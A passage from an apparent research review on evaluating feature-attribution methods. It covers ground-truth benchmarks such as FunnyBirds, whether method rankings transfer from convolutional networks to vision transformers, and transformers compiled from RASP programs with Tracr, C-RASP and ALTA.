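Measuring the effect of removal avoids these assumptions but can be criticized as circular. A method that removed the same five parts from a FunnyBird and recorded the logits would score perfectly, because it would repeat the calculation that produced the ground truth. Sarpong and Commey point out a similar problem with using completeness as a metric, since methods that satisfy it by design pass trivially. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) is an extreme case, because it checked its ground truth against explanations from LIME.

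Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge that many attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, use the same formula as the paper's ground truth. They criticise an earlier benchmark for assuming that LIME is correct, but don't discuss whether their own formula gives these methods an advantage.

Hesse and colleagues come closer to a reply. They argue that an explanation should approximate the model's causal structure, and that interventions are a way to discover it. They accept that the approximation is crude. Deleting one part at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. The real model may not do this, but most attribution methods also report one score per feature. In their 2024 paper, they add that no single degree of simplification is correct.

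The first argument is sound. If removing the beak lowers the logit by 3, that is a fact about the network, regardless of which attribution methods agree with it. The second is weaker, because a method can report one score per feature and still take combinations into account. Suppose a network adds 4 to a logit if the correct beak, the correct tail or both are present, and 1 if the correct wings are present. Removing only the beak or only the tail changes nothing, so single deletion, like occlusion, gives them 0 each and the wings 1, whereas Shapley values give the beak and tail 2 each and the wings 1. The ranking is reversed, so a method that calculates Shapley values exactly would correlate negatively with single deletion on these three parts. FunnyBirds makes this kind of redundancy more likely, since a few parts are often enough to identify the class.

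The published results don't show a general advantage for removal methods. On FunnyBirds, RISE has the highest single-deletion score on the vision transformer, but Grad-CAM scores higher than RISE on VGG16, and integrated gradients scores higher on ResNet-50. RISE hides random areas instead of cleanly removing a part, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the ground truth. On silhouettes, LIME and KernelSHAP fill removed areas with black, as the ground truth does, but still have a slightly lower SIM than the gradient methods. On tables, the same formula favours the gradient because the step is so small.

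So the test favours whichever method makes the same kind of change as the ground truth, which need not be a removal method. A high score shows that a method predicts the effect of that particular change. This is the right test for someone who wants to know what would happen if the beak were missing, but a poor basis for ranking methods that define importance differently.

FunnyBirds would allow a fairer comparison with little computation. Each bird has five parts, so there are only 32 combinations of present and missing parts, and the training images include birds with any number of parts missing. A benchmark could run the network on all 32 versions of each bird and calculate exact Shapley values as well as single-deletion effects. It could then score each method against the quantity it is meant to estimate, and report separately how much the Shapley values and single-deletion effects differ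 for that network.

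## Whether rankings of methods carry over from convolutional networks to vision transformers

Most of the test results so far, including those from AttributionLab and DiFull, come from convolutional networks. They apply to vision transformers only if a method that does well on one kind of network also does well on the other.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks. They used the same 1,000 photographs throughout, taken from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes each object's outline. They used each method to explain the class that the network predicted, and converted all maps to absolute values between 0 and 1 before scoring them.

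| Network | How information moves between parts of the image |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches, plus a class token |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows, which shift between layers |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a lower-resolution copy of the features |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid spanning the image |
| MobileViT-v2 | A mixture of convolution and attention |
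| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Linear attention, a cheaper formula without the softmax |

Eleven methods run on all eight networks. Six use gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, input × gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and GradientSHAP. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are class-activation methods, and occlusion, RISE and LIME perturb the input.

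The other two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, can't run on ResNet-50 because it has no attention. Among the seven transformers, they work only on ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a class token that attends to every patch, and the published rules for AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, cover only standard softmax attention. Such gaps are common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports results for IBA on three convolutional networks but not on a vision transformer, and there seems to be no published version of IBA for vision transformers.

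### Bounding boxes and outlines

In this study's pointing game, a map counts as correct if its highest value falls anywhere inside the object's bounding box. The boxes cover 59% of the average image, and random points scored 0.61. Almost any map with a single peak near the centre scores well, and eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured, for six of the methods, the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. The table shows three of these six.

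| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM++, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | Grad-CAM++, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
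| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On the networks where Grad-CAM has a perfect bounding-box score, only 51% to 60% of its attribution lies on the object. When the methods are scored by the object's outline instead, VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM does badly on EfficientViT by both measures. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ scores below chance by bounding box, which Nishankar and colleagues describe as a collapse, but by outline it scores well above chance and comes second of the six methods.

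### How far the rankings agree

Box rankings from pairs of networks had an average rank correlation of 0.35, and Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings transfer only weakly. But they distrust the box measure, and the average depends heavily on the two EfficientViT networks. Recalculated from the published scores without those two, the average is 0.63. ResNet-50's outline ranking of the six methods has a correlation of between 0.82 and 0.97 with the outline rankings on the other five transformers, and of about −0.1 with those on each EfficientViT. Six methods allow only a coarse comparison, but the results give little support to a general divide between convolutional networks and transformers.

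Agreement also varies between metrics. For each metric, the study reports a Friedman test of whether methods keep a consistent order across networks. With 11 methods and 8 networks, the average rank correlation is (χ²/10 − 1)/7, where χ² is the test statistic. This formula reproduces the published 0.35 for bounding boxes and gives the other values below.

| Metric | What it measures | Average rank correlation between networks |
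|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | 0.74 |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the map changes when the image changes slightly | 0.38 |
| Pointing game | Whether the peak is in the bounding box | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Whether removing high-scoring pixels changes the output most | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | The same idea, with randomly chosen pixels | −0.02 |

Sparseness transfers best, partly because it reflects each method's resolution, which changes little between networks. It says nothing about whether a map is correct.

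Rankings by faithfulness correlation don't carry over at all, probably because of noise. The test works like Sensitivity-N, here with 20 random sets of 224 features per image. If attribution and output were unrelated, the correlation would still vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, and the reported standard deviations are between 0.22 and 0.25. The averages all lie between −0.072 and 0.085, and the Friedman test found no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57). Taking absolute values of the attributions adds to the problem, because a pixel that counts against the class is then treated as evidence for it. A ranking by this metric would change from network to network even if every method were equally faithful on all of them.

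Some scores may also rest on fewer than 1,000 images. All 33 box scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 end in an even digit, such as 0.84 and 0.88. This would happen with 50 images, because each image would count for 0.02, but with 1,000 images about half the scores should end in an odd digit. At 50 images, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences in rank could be due to chance. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is too large to be chance, and the outline scores confirm it.

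Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But its box score of 0.64 barely exceeded chance, and its maps were nearly flat. A map that hardly depends on the image will be stable however the network works. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports better results for rollout with other metrics. A small vision transformer explained by rollout had a deletion score of 0.21, where lower is better, while two families of convolutional networks scored about 0.5. This doesn't show that rollout is the better method, because the network changed too. Hesse and colleagues warn that deletion curves are unsuitable for comparing networks because they depend on how confident a network's outputs are.

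### Which architectural causes were tested

Nishankar and colleagues offer the most evidence for their account of Grad-CAM++. This method weights each location in a feature map by

α = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃ × ΣA)

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the logit with respect to the activation there, and ΣA is the sum of the map's activations. If the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel, α becomes very large. With D₂ = 1, for example, α is 10 if the second term is −1.9 and 100 if it is −1.99. The team argues that global attention makes cancellation likely, because every patch affects the logit through the same softmax.

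They reran Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 100 images with code that differed only in this weighting. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, the two were equally stable. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median sensitivity of 2.03, compared with 0.24 for Grad-CAM, and its sensitivity reached 523 on the worst image. On MaxViT-S, it failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. The weighting clearly causes the instability of Grad-CAM++, but the role of attention is less certain, partly because they didn't report the denominators. Also, on MaxViT-S they applied the method to the final feature map, which comes after all the attention layers, so the derivatives in the formula don't pass through any softmax attention.

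They propose that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT because linear attention spreads information across the whole image and flattens the final features. They measured the flatness on 20 images and found that the features varied about half as much across locations as in Swin-B (0.29 against 0.56), but they did not test whether this causes the failure. Global mixing alone can't explain it, since every patch in ViT-B/16 also attends to every other and Grad-CAM does well there. Grad-CAM may correctly identify which cells of the final map EfficientViT uses and still produce a wrong heatmap, because it assumes that each cell describes the matching part of the image. That may not be true in a network that mixes information across locations.

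VarGrad's max-sensitivity was 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that added noise causes abrupt changes at the edges of Swin's windows, but they call this a hypothesis and note that a few extreme images dominate the average. Plain gradients also localise worse on Swin-B than on ResNet-50 (0.62 against 0.82 by bounding box). Shifted windows may not explain this gap, because plain gradients score the same 0.62 on PVT-v2, which has none.

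None of these comparisons changes the type of attention while keeping the rest of the network the same. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the team says it can't separate the effects of architecture from those of size. The study includes only one convolutional network, so it also can't show how much rankings vary between convolutional networks.

### The same name for different calculations

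A method may also need changes before it can run on a transformer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists several places where published versions of Grad-CAM get their features, including patch embeddings, attention outputs, MLP activations and the residual stream. *LeGrad* (2024) reports results for Grad-CAM with and without the class token and describes both versions as valid, although including the token gave slightly better scores.

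The implementation can greatly affect whether a method looks less stable on a transformer. In the main experiment of Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM's max-sensitivity was 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 1.94 on ViT-B/16, so it seemed seven times less stable on the transformer. When they reran the experiment with different code, the averages were 0.32 and 0.27, and Grad-CAM was no longer less stable on the transformer. They acknowledge that the result depends on the implementation and the chosen layer.

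### Other comparisons find more agreement

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, evaluated 17 methods with 20 metrics. For images they used two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, and one vision transformer, DeiT. They found that most methods ranked similarly on both kinds of network, and that the evidence didn't support a fundamental difference between them. Calculated from their published ranks for faithfulness on images, the correlation between the convolutional networks and the transformer is 0.72 for the 14 methods that run on both. Rankings were generally more similar between the two convolutional networks than between either one and the transformer, so architecture made some difference.

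The main exceptions were class-activation methods and layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM++ ranked 4th of 14 for faithfulness on the convolutional networks and 14th of 17 on the transformer. Relevance propagation needed different rules on the transformer, which Klein and colleagues say affected its performance.

Hesse and colleagues' ImageNet version of single deletion comes closer to a ground truth. Scores were lower on ViT-B/16 than on VGG-16 or ResNet-50, but the ranking of methods stayed fairly stable. On FunnyBirds, however, the best of the common methods was different for each of the three architectures, so rankings can also change between two convolutional networks.

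Together, these studies suggest that class-activation methods are the most likely to change rank on a transformer, while the other methods often keep their order. This conclusion is weaker than the claim by Nishankar and colleagues that rankings don't transfer. However, they found the largest changes with linear attention, which neither of the other two studies tested.

### When the metric depends on the architecture

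In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show how a metric can itself give different results on different architectures. They removed patches from photographs by blacking them out for ResNet-50 and by dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer, ViT-S. ResNet-50 often responded to the pattern of black squares and predicted classes such as "maze" or "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained, while ViT-S continued to predict related classes.

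They then removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. On ViT-S, it changed more often than when random regions were removed, but on ResNet-50 it changed about as often. The test would therefore rate LIME as informative on ViT-S and no better than chance on ResNet-50. Part of this difference may arise because LIME's explanations are worse on ResNet-50, since LIME also removes regions to calculate its scores and the black squares may have distorted those scores too. The test can't show how much of the difference comes from worse explanations and how much from worse measurement. AttributionLab similarly found that unfamiliar replacement pixels disturb perturbation metrics.

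An outline avoids this problem because it doesn't require removing anything, but it shows only where the object is. If ViT-B/16 relies on the background more than ResNet-50 does, a faithful method should put more attribution outside the outline on ViT-B/16, so the method will score lower on that model. Nishankar and colleagues have no ground truth about what any of their networks use, so a method's lower rank on a transformer isn't evidence that it is less faithful there.

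It is still unsafe to assume that a result from a convolutional testbed holds for transformers, especially for a method like Grad-CAM, whose calculation changes with the architecture. Checking whether it does requires a transformer for which the correct attribution is known.

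## Tracr: programs compiled into transformer weights

One way to get a transformer with known workings is to write its computation as a program and have a compiler set the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes such a compiler, built at Google DeepMind.

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each RASP operation corresponds roughly to something a transformer layer can do.

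### The RASP language

One of RASP's two kinds of variable is the sequence operation, or s-op, which holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in s-op `tokens` holds (h, e, l, l, o) and `indices` holds (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). A program can apply a function at each position separately, as an MLP does in a transformer. For example, 3 × `indices` gives (0, 3, 6, 9, 12).

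The other kind of variable is a selector, a square table of zeros and ones that records which positions each position reads from. The `select` operation makes a selector by comparing two s-ops. The `aggregate` operation then gives each position the average of the values it selects. Suppose the values are (10, 20, 30), the first position selects only itself, the second selects nothing, and the third selects the first two. The result is (10, 0, 15). Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head.

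Lindner and colleagues' main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second lets each position select itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the marks are (1, 0, 0, 1) and the fractions are (1, ½, ⅓, ½).

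### From program to weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each node can produce. This is possible because the designer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance.
3. It translates each node into a block of weights. Operations on single positions become MLPs, and each combination of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
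4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones it depends on. It does this with rules of thumb, so the model may have more layers than it needs.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for every variable and connects the blocks.
6. It merges blocks that share a layer and produces the final weight matrices.

A categorical variable, which has a fixed list of possible values, takes up one dimension per value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest. A numerical variable takes up a single dimension.

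The compiled fraction program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including indicators for the tokens, the positions and a start-of-sequence marker, as well as a constant 1. The other two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, beginning with attention, so this model has four layers although it needs only two. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. The first MLP writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x". The second attention layer has one head, which averages the `is_x` values and writes the result into `frac_prevs`, which the model outputs.

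Softmax gives every position some weight, so the head can't select positions perfectly, but Tracr gets very close by multiplying the attention scores by 100. At the "a" in "xacx", the head should select the first "x" and the "a" itself. These get a score of 100, the two later tokens get 0, and the start marker gets 50. After the softmax, each selected token has an attention weight of almost exactly ½, and the marker has about 10⁻²². If a position selects nothing, the marker has the highest score and gets nearly all the attention, which lets the head return 0, as RASP requires.

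A second example sorts a list of distinct numbers. The model first counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one. For the list (3, 1, 2), the counts are (2, 0, 1), which are the target positions, counted from 0. The counting also relies on the start marker. For each number, the first attention head attends equally to the marker and to the w smaller numbers, so the marker receives 1/(1 + w) of the attention, and the next MLP calculates w from this. A second attention head then moves each number to its target position.

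### Limits on size and range

Tracr can compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, including sorting and checking that brackets match. But its way of representing variables makes the models large for what they do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, the indicators for tokens and positions alone would take about 51,000 dimensions. Every other variable gets its own orthogonal subspace, meaning dimensions that no other variable uses, and keeps it through the whole network even if only one layer needs it, whereas a trained network is likely to reuse its dimensions.

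MLPs grow quickly too. For a function of two categorical variables, the first layer of the MLP encodes every pair of values, so two variables with 100 values each require 10,000 hidden units. For numerical variables, the MLP divides the input range into intervals and returns a stored value for each, which only approximates most functions.

Tracr's attention heads can compare only two variables at a time, and both must be categorical. A condition such as "the same letter *and* the same word length" therefore needs an extra variable that represents both properties together. The number of dimensions it takes up is the product of the original variables' dimension counts.

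Multiplying the scores by 100 makes attention very sensitive to small changes. If the indicator for one of the two selected tokens falls from 1 to 0.99, that token's score falls from 100 to 99 and its attention weight from ½ to about 0.27. This never happens with ordinary inputs, because the indicators are always 0 or 1. But some attribution methods average or interpolate activations, which creates values in between. The very narrow colour detectors in AttributionLab cause a similar problem for integrated gradients.

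Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in most trained transformers, so tests on them can't reveal errors in how a method handles it. RASP programs return definite answers, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Lindner and colleagues note that RASP can't express raising or lowering some of these probabilities, as circuits in language models often do.

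### Exact compilation from C-RASP

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) criticises RASP for assuming that attention can select positions perfectly using any test, and that an MLP can compute any function. Tracr drops some of these assumptions, but it needs a maximum input length and approximates some calculations. Yang and Chiang prove that programs in their own more restricted language, C-RASP, compile exactly into transformers with ordinary softmax attention and layer normalisation, for inputs of any length.

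A C-RASP program works with true-or-false values and whole-number counts. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not". Only one operation moves information between positions, and it counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. These operations are enough to check whether a string of round brackets is balanced. At each position, the program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It marks a violation wherever the closing count is larger, and then counts the violations. The string is balanced if there are no violations and the two bracket counts are equal at the end.

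The compiled attention heads attend equally to every position so far, which softmax can do exactly by giving all positions the same score. Attention computes averages, not sums, so a count C at position i becomes C/(i + 1), where the extra 1 is for the start marker. The model can still compare two counts, because dividing both by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. Yang and Chiang store each value together with its negative, which keeps the vector's average at zero. Layer normalisation can then only rescale the vector, and the construction removes the rescaling where necessary.

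In return, a head can't pick out one particular position, such as the previous token or a token's target position in a sorted list. C-RASP doesn't seem able to check that brackets of two types are nested correctly, or to detect two consecutive "a" tokens, although Yang and Chiang haven't proved either limit. It also can't return the fraction of "x" tokens as a number, but it can check whether at least half the tokens so far are "x" by testing whether twice the count of "x" is at least the count of all tokens.

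The guarantee of exactness assumes unlimited numerical precision. A difference of one between two counts becomes 1/(i + 1), so on a very long input a real computer would round it away. Yang and Chiang's paper is theoretical and doesn't include a collection of compiled models, but Yang and Chiang suggest that an implementation of C-RASP would be suitable for experiments.

### Larger programs with ALTA

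*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces another language and compiler, which make more complicated programs practical. ALTA supports loops by using the same weights in every layer, so each layer repeats the same step.

One of its programs determines whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The first position's result is its own value. In each layer, the next position takes its left neighbour's result and flips it if its own value is 1. For the input (1, 0, 1), the second position gets 1 in the first layer, and the third gets 0 in the second layer. The last result is 0, so the number of ones is even.

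ALTA also replaces the lookup tables in the MLPs with rules that cover only the combinations of values that change something. To recognise 1,000 five-letter words, for example, a full table would need 26⁵ entries (about 11.9 million), whereas ALTA needs 1,000 rules.

Shaw and colleagues used this to solve SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP dimensions. It answers every example in the dataset correctly, but it takes many small steps and needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples. ALTA's models still lack layer normalisation, have only limited support for numerical variables, and cannot represent a probability distribution over outputs.

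### A collection of programs

A convincing test of an attribution method needs many models, and RASP programs are slow to write. For *TracrBench* (2024), Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled 121 programs and the transformers compiled from them. They chose simple tasks, mostly from ideas suggested by language models, and asked GPT-4 to write a program for each. GPT-4 wrote 49 correctly, and they wrote the other 72 by hand.

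Every program had to run without errors, give the same outputs as an ordinary Python function on 1,000 random inputs, pass Tracr's validator, compile without errors, and still give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs once compiled. The inputs have at most ten tokens. Most programs contain between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest contains 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

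Thurnherr and Scheurer also tested whether language models could write such programs. They used 20 of the 121 programs as examples in the prompt and the other 101 as test tasks. GPT-4-turbo, with up to five attempts at each task, solved 57, mostly the easier ones. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty came mainly from RASP. These results are for models from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the limits to diminish as models improved.

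### Compression made the models less certain

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They inserted a matrix W wherever a layer reads from or writes to it, which reduces it from D dimensions to a smaller number d. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, to minimise

error in the final output + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term penalises the compressed model for departing from the original computation.

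The fraction program shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without a noticeable loss in performance. Lindner and colleagues examined W in a version with 8 dimensions and found that it kept what the program needed. The indicators for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need, had disappeared. The indicator for "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions of their own, while the position indicators shared dimensions. This sharing, called superposition, seems to be common in trained networks, so the compressed model was more realistic in this respect. The 6-dimensional version may not work in the same way as the 8-dimensional one.

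After compression, the sorting program was still almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original model was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the two models represent target positions. The original model has a separate dimension for each possible target, whereas the compressed model seems to represent the target as a number in a single dimension.

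The model probably still found each number's target position and then moved the number there. A test of which layer does what might therefore still give sensible results, but a test of how the model represents target positions would be scored against the wrong answer. Near-perfect accuracy did not reveal the change, and neither the frozen weights nor the penalty on each layer prevented it. Lindner and colleagues found it because they could compare every layer with the original. InterpBench later trained new networks to follow compiled circuits instead.

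### Do trained transformers contain programs like these?

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed Tracr's process, turning trained transformers into programs to look for RASP-like mechanisms.

Huang and colleagues' method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP that uses softmax weights instead of zeros and ones. The translation is exact if each layer normalisation can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. The resulting program has a variable for every path through the network, so it can be enormous. The method then removes parts that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple rules such as "select the positions where the key equals the query". They count a program as successful if it makes exactly the same predictions as the network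 on at least 90% of inputs.

The models were small GPT-2-style transformers, trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and then tested on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The method found programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models generalised to the longer inputs, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which they did. It failed for the models that didn't generalise, which were trained on three other algorithmic tasks and three other formal languages.

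One extracted program is very close to Tracr's main example, the fraction program, but applies to all characters at once. Its task is to find the most frequent character in a string. The method reduced the translation of a four-layer model from 16,201,616 lines to three. The remaining program averages the token indicators over the string, which gives each character's share, and uses these shares as the logits.

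The sorting programs are less alike. The trained model writes the sorted list one number at a time. After each number, an attention head attends to the smallest input number larger than the one just written. The compiled model calculates every target position at once. Part of this difference comes from the task, since the compiled model doesn't have to produce its output token by token. But a designer who knew only that a model could sort might easily have compiled a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

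These results are good evidence that training can produce RASP-like programs. They don't show how often it does, because Huang and colleagues kept only the model that generalised best to longer inputs for each task. The trained networks also contain much that the short programs leave out. An attribution method applied to the four-layer model has to handle all its paths, even if a three-line program describes what matters. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, but think it might contain such programs for individual tasks.

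Other evidence suggests that training favours short, parallel calculations over long loops. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether the number of ones in an input is even or odd, using inputs with at most 20 ones. The models coped with somewhat longer inputs but not with more ones than they had seen in training. This fits a program that counts all the ones in a single step and looks up whether the total is even, rather than ALTA's step-by-step program, which some of the networks could have represented. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) report a similar pattern in *Mind The Gap* for graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. These networks learned breadth-first search, which can process many nodes at once, more easily than depth-first search, which seems to require one step after another. Saldyt and Kambhampati also point out that compiled weights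 are sparse, meaning mostly zero, while learned solutions are often dense. If the preference for parallel calculations holds more widely, C-RASP's counting programs are a better guide to trained transformers than a SCAN program with hundreds of layers.

### What a designer writes and what training produces

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) objects that a compiled specification contains whatever its author wrote, which may not be what a trained model does. The preprint compares a hand-written specification with a small trained transformer on a task with three types of nested brackets. McCann had intended to compile the specification with Tracr, but it wasn't available in the offline computing environment. The specification used 3 attention heads and 15 MLP neurons. According to McCann, the trained model used all 8 of its heads, to varying degrees, and all 256 neurons in each of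 its two layers.

The general objection is right, but these numbers exaggerate the difference. One of the 8 heads had no measurable effect when McCann removed it, and a circuit-finding method kept only 6. The claim about neurons is based on all of them having nonzero weights, which doesn't show that they all matter. Two of the roles in the specification, tracking bracket depth and matching bracket types, appeared in the trained model, though in different heads.

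McCann instead treats the trained model itself as the specification and labels its parts. This can't misrepresent the model's weights, but it leaves no independent answer to test against. McCann acknowledges that several of the preprint's tests therefore pass by construction.

A task that a compiler can handle may still have many correct programs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count instead. They produced 100 trained variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate. This is the Rashomon effect again, but with each mechanism known in advance. They used the models to test a method that compares networks' internal representations. It gave pairs of different sorting programs an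 average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 for pairs of a sorting and a counting program. The same set could test component attribution, because a method that gave the same account of all six programs would be describing the task and not the network.

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on a compiled model as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation. Compiled models are simpler than trained ones, and a method may do well only because each variable has its own dimensions. A designer can remove this advantage by rotating the residual stream, which mixes the dimensions without changing what the model computes. The model is still small, however, and its mechanism is still simple.

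Thurnherr and Scheurer consider compiled models unsuitable for developing methods, because their weights are so unlike trained ones, but suitable for testing them, because they think any method that works on trained transformers should also work on Tracr's. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a method might rely on something that trained models have and compiled models lack. Their caution seems justified, given how sharply Tracr's attention weights respond to a 1% change. As with AttributionLab, whether a failure carries over to trained networks depends on its cause. Rerunning the method with a factor other than 100 would show whether the sharp attention was responsible.

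## From known transformer weights to the importance of each token

The weights of a compiled transformer determine its output for every input, but not how much credit each token deserves. For example, the fraction program returns the share of tokens so far that are "x", so its output at the last position of "xacx" is 2/4.

One way to measure the importance of the "a" is to change it to "c". Two of the four tokens are still "x", so the output stays the same and the "a" has an importance of 0. Another way is to hide the "a" from every attention head. Two of the remaining three tokens are "x", so the output rises to 2/3 and the importance of the "a" is 2/4 − 2/3 = −1/6. Replacing the first "x" with "a" lowers the output to 1/4, so the importance of that "x" is 1/4. Hiding it instead lowers the output to 1/3, so its importance is 1/6.

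All four values are exact. Replacing a token shows what would have happened with a different token in that place, and hiding it shows what would have happened with none. The table adds some other definitions, and its values are derived from the program, not taken from a published experiment. The random token is equally likely to be "a", "b", "c" or "x".

| Definition of importance | Each "x" | "a" and "c", each |
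|---|---|---|
| Replace one token with "a" | 1/4 | 0 |
| Replace one token with "x" | 0 | −1/4 |
| Replace one token with a random token | 3/16 | −1/16 |
| Hide one token | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Shapley value, replacing with "a" | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley value, hiding | 31/72 | −13/72 |

Under replacement, each position adds either 0 or 1/4 to the output regardless of the other tokens, so Shapley values agree with replacing one token at a time. Hiding a token changes how many tokens the head averages over, so each token's effect depends on which others are visible. An "x" that is revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1. One revealed second, third or last raises it by 1/3, 2/9 or 1/6 on average. The mean of these four changes, 31/72, is the Shapley value of each "x". Together the two "x" tokens get more than the whole output of 2/4, so "a" and "c" get −13/72 each.

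This calculation gives the empty input an output of 0. That fits the way Tracr builds attention heads, since when no other token is available, all the attention goes to the start marker, which isn't an "x". But the share of "x" among no tokens is 0/0, and another designer might set it to 1/2. The Shapley values would then be 11/36 for each "x" and −11/36 for each other token.

### Replacing, hiding and deleting

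Researchers use both kinds of definition on language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) estimates a token's importance by removing it and measuring the change in the predicted probability. ReAgent, a method that *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses for comparison, repeatedly replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on choices that define the attribution, and they count the meaning of "absent" as one of these choices.

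Removing a token can mean hiding it or deleting it, and deleting it also moves the later tokens. Suppose a program checks whether the fourth token is "x". On "xacx", replacing or hiding the "a" leaves the output at 1. Deleting it moves the last "x" to third place, so the output falls to 0 and the "a" gets an importance of 1.

Hiding a token with an attention mask may not remove all of its influence. The mask stops other positions from reading the token, but the token's embedding stays in the residual stream at its own position. If the model's answer comes from that position, an MLP there can use the token even though the mask hides it from every attention head. The fraction program avoids this problem because its output comes entirely from an attention head.

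A trained language model may respond oddly to an implausible replacement or to a gap in the sequence. A compiled model handles both as its program specifies, as long as the replacement is in its vocabulary. Researchers can therefore compare these definitions without the Unseen Data Effect that AttributionLab simulated. A vector of zeros, a common baseline for gradient methods, is not a token, so the program doesn't specify an output for it.

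### Redundant tokens

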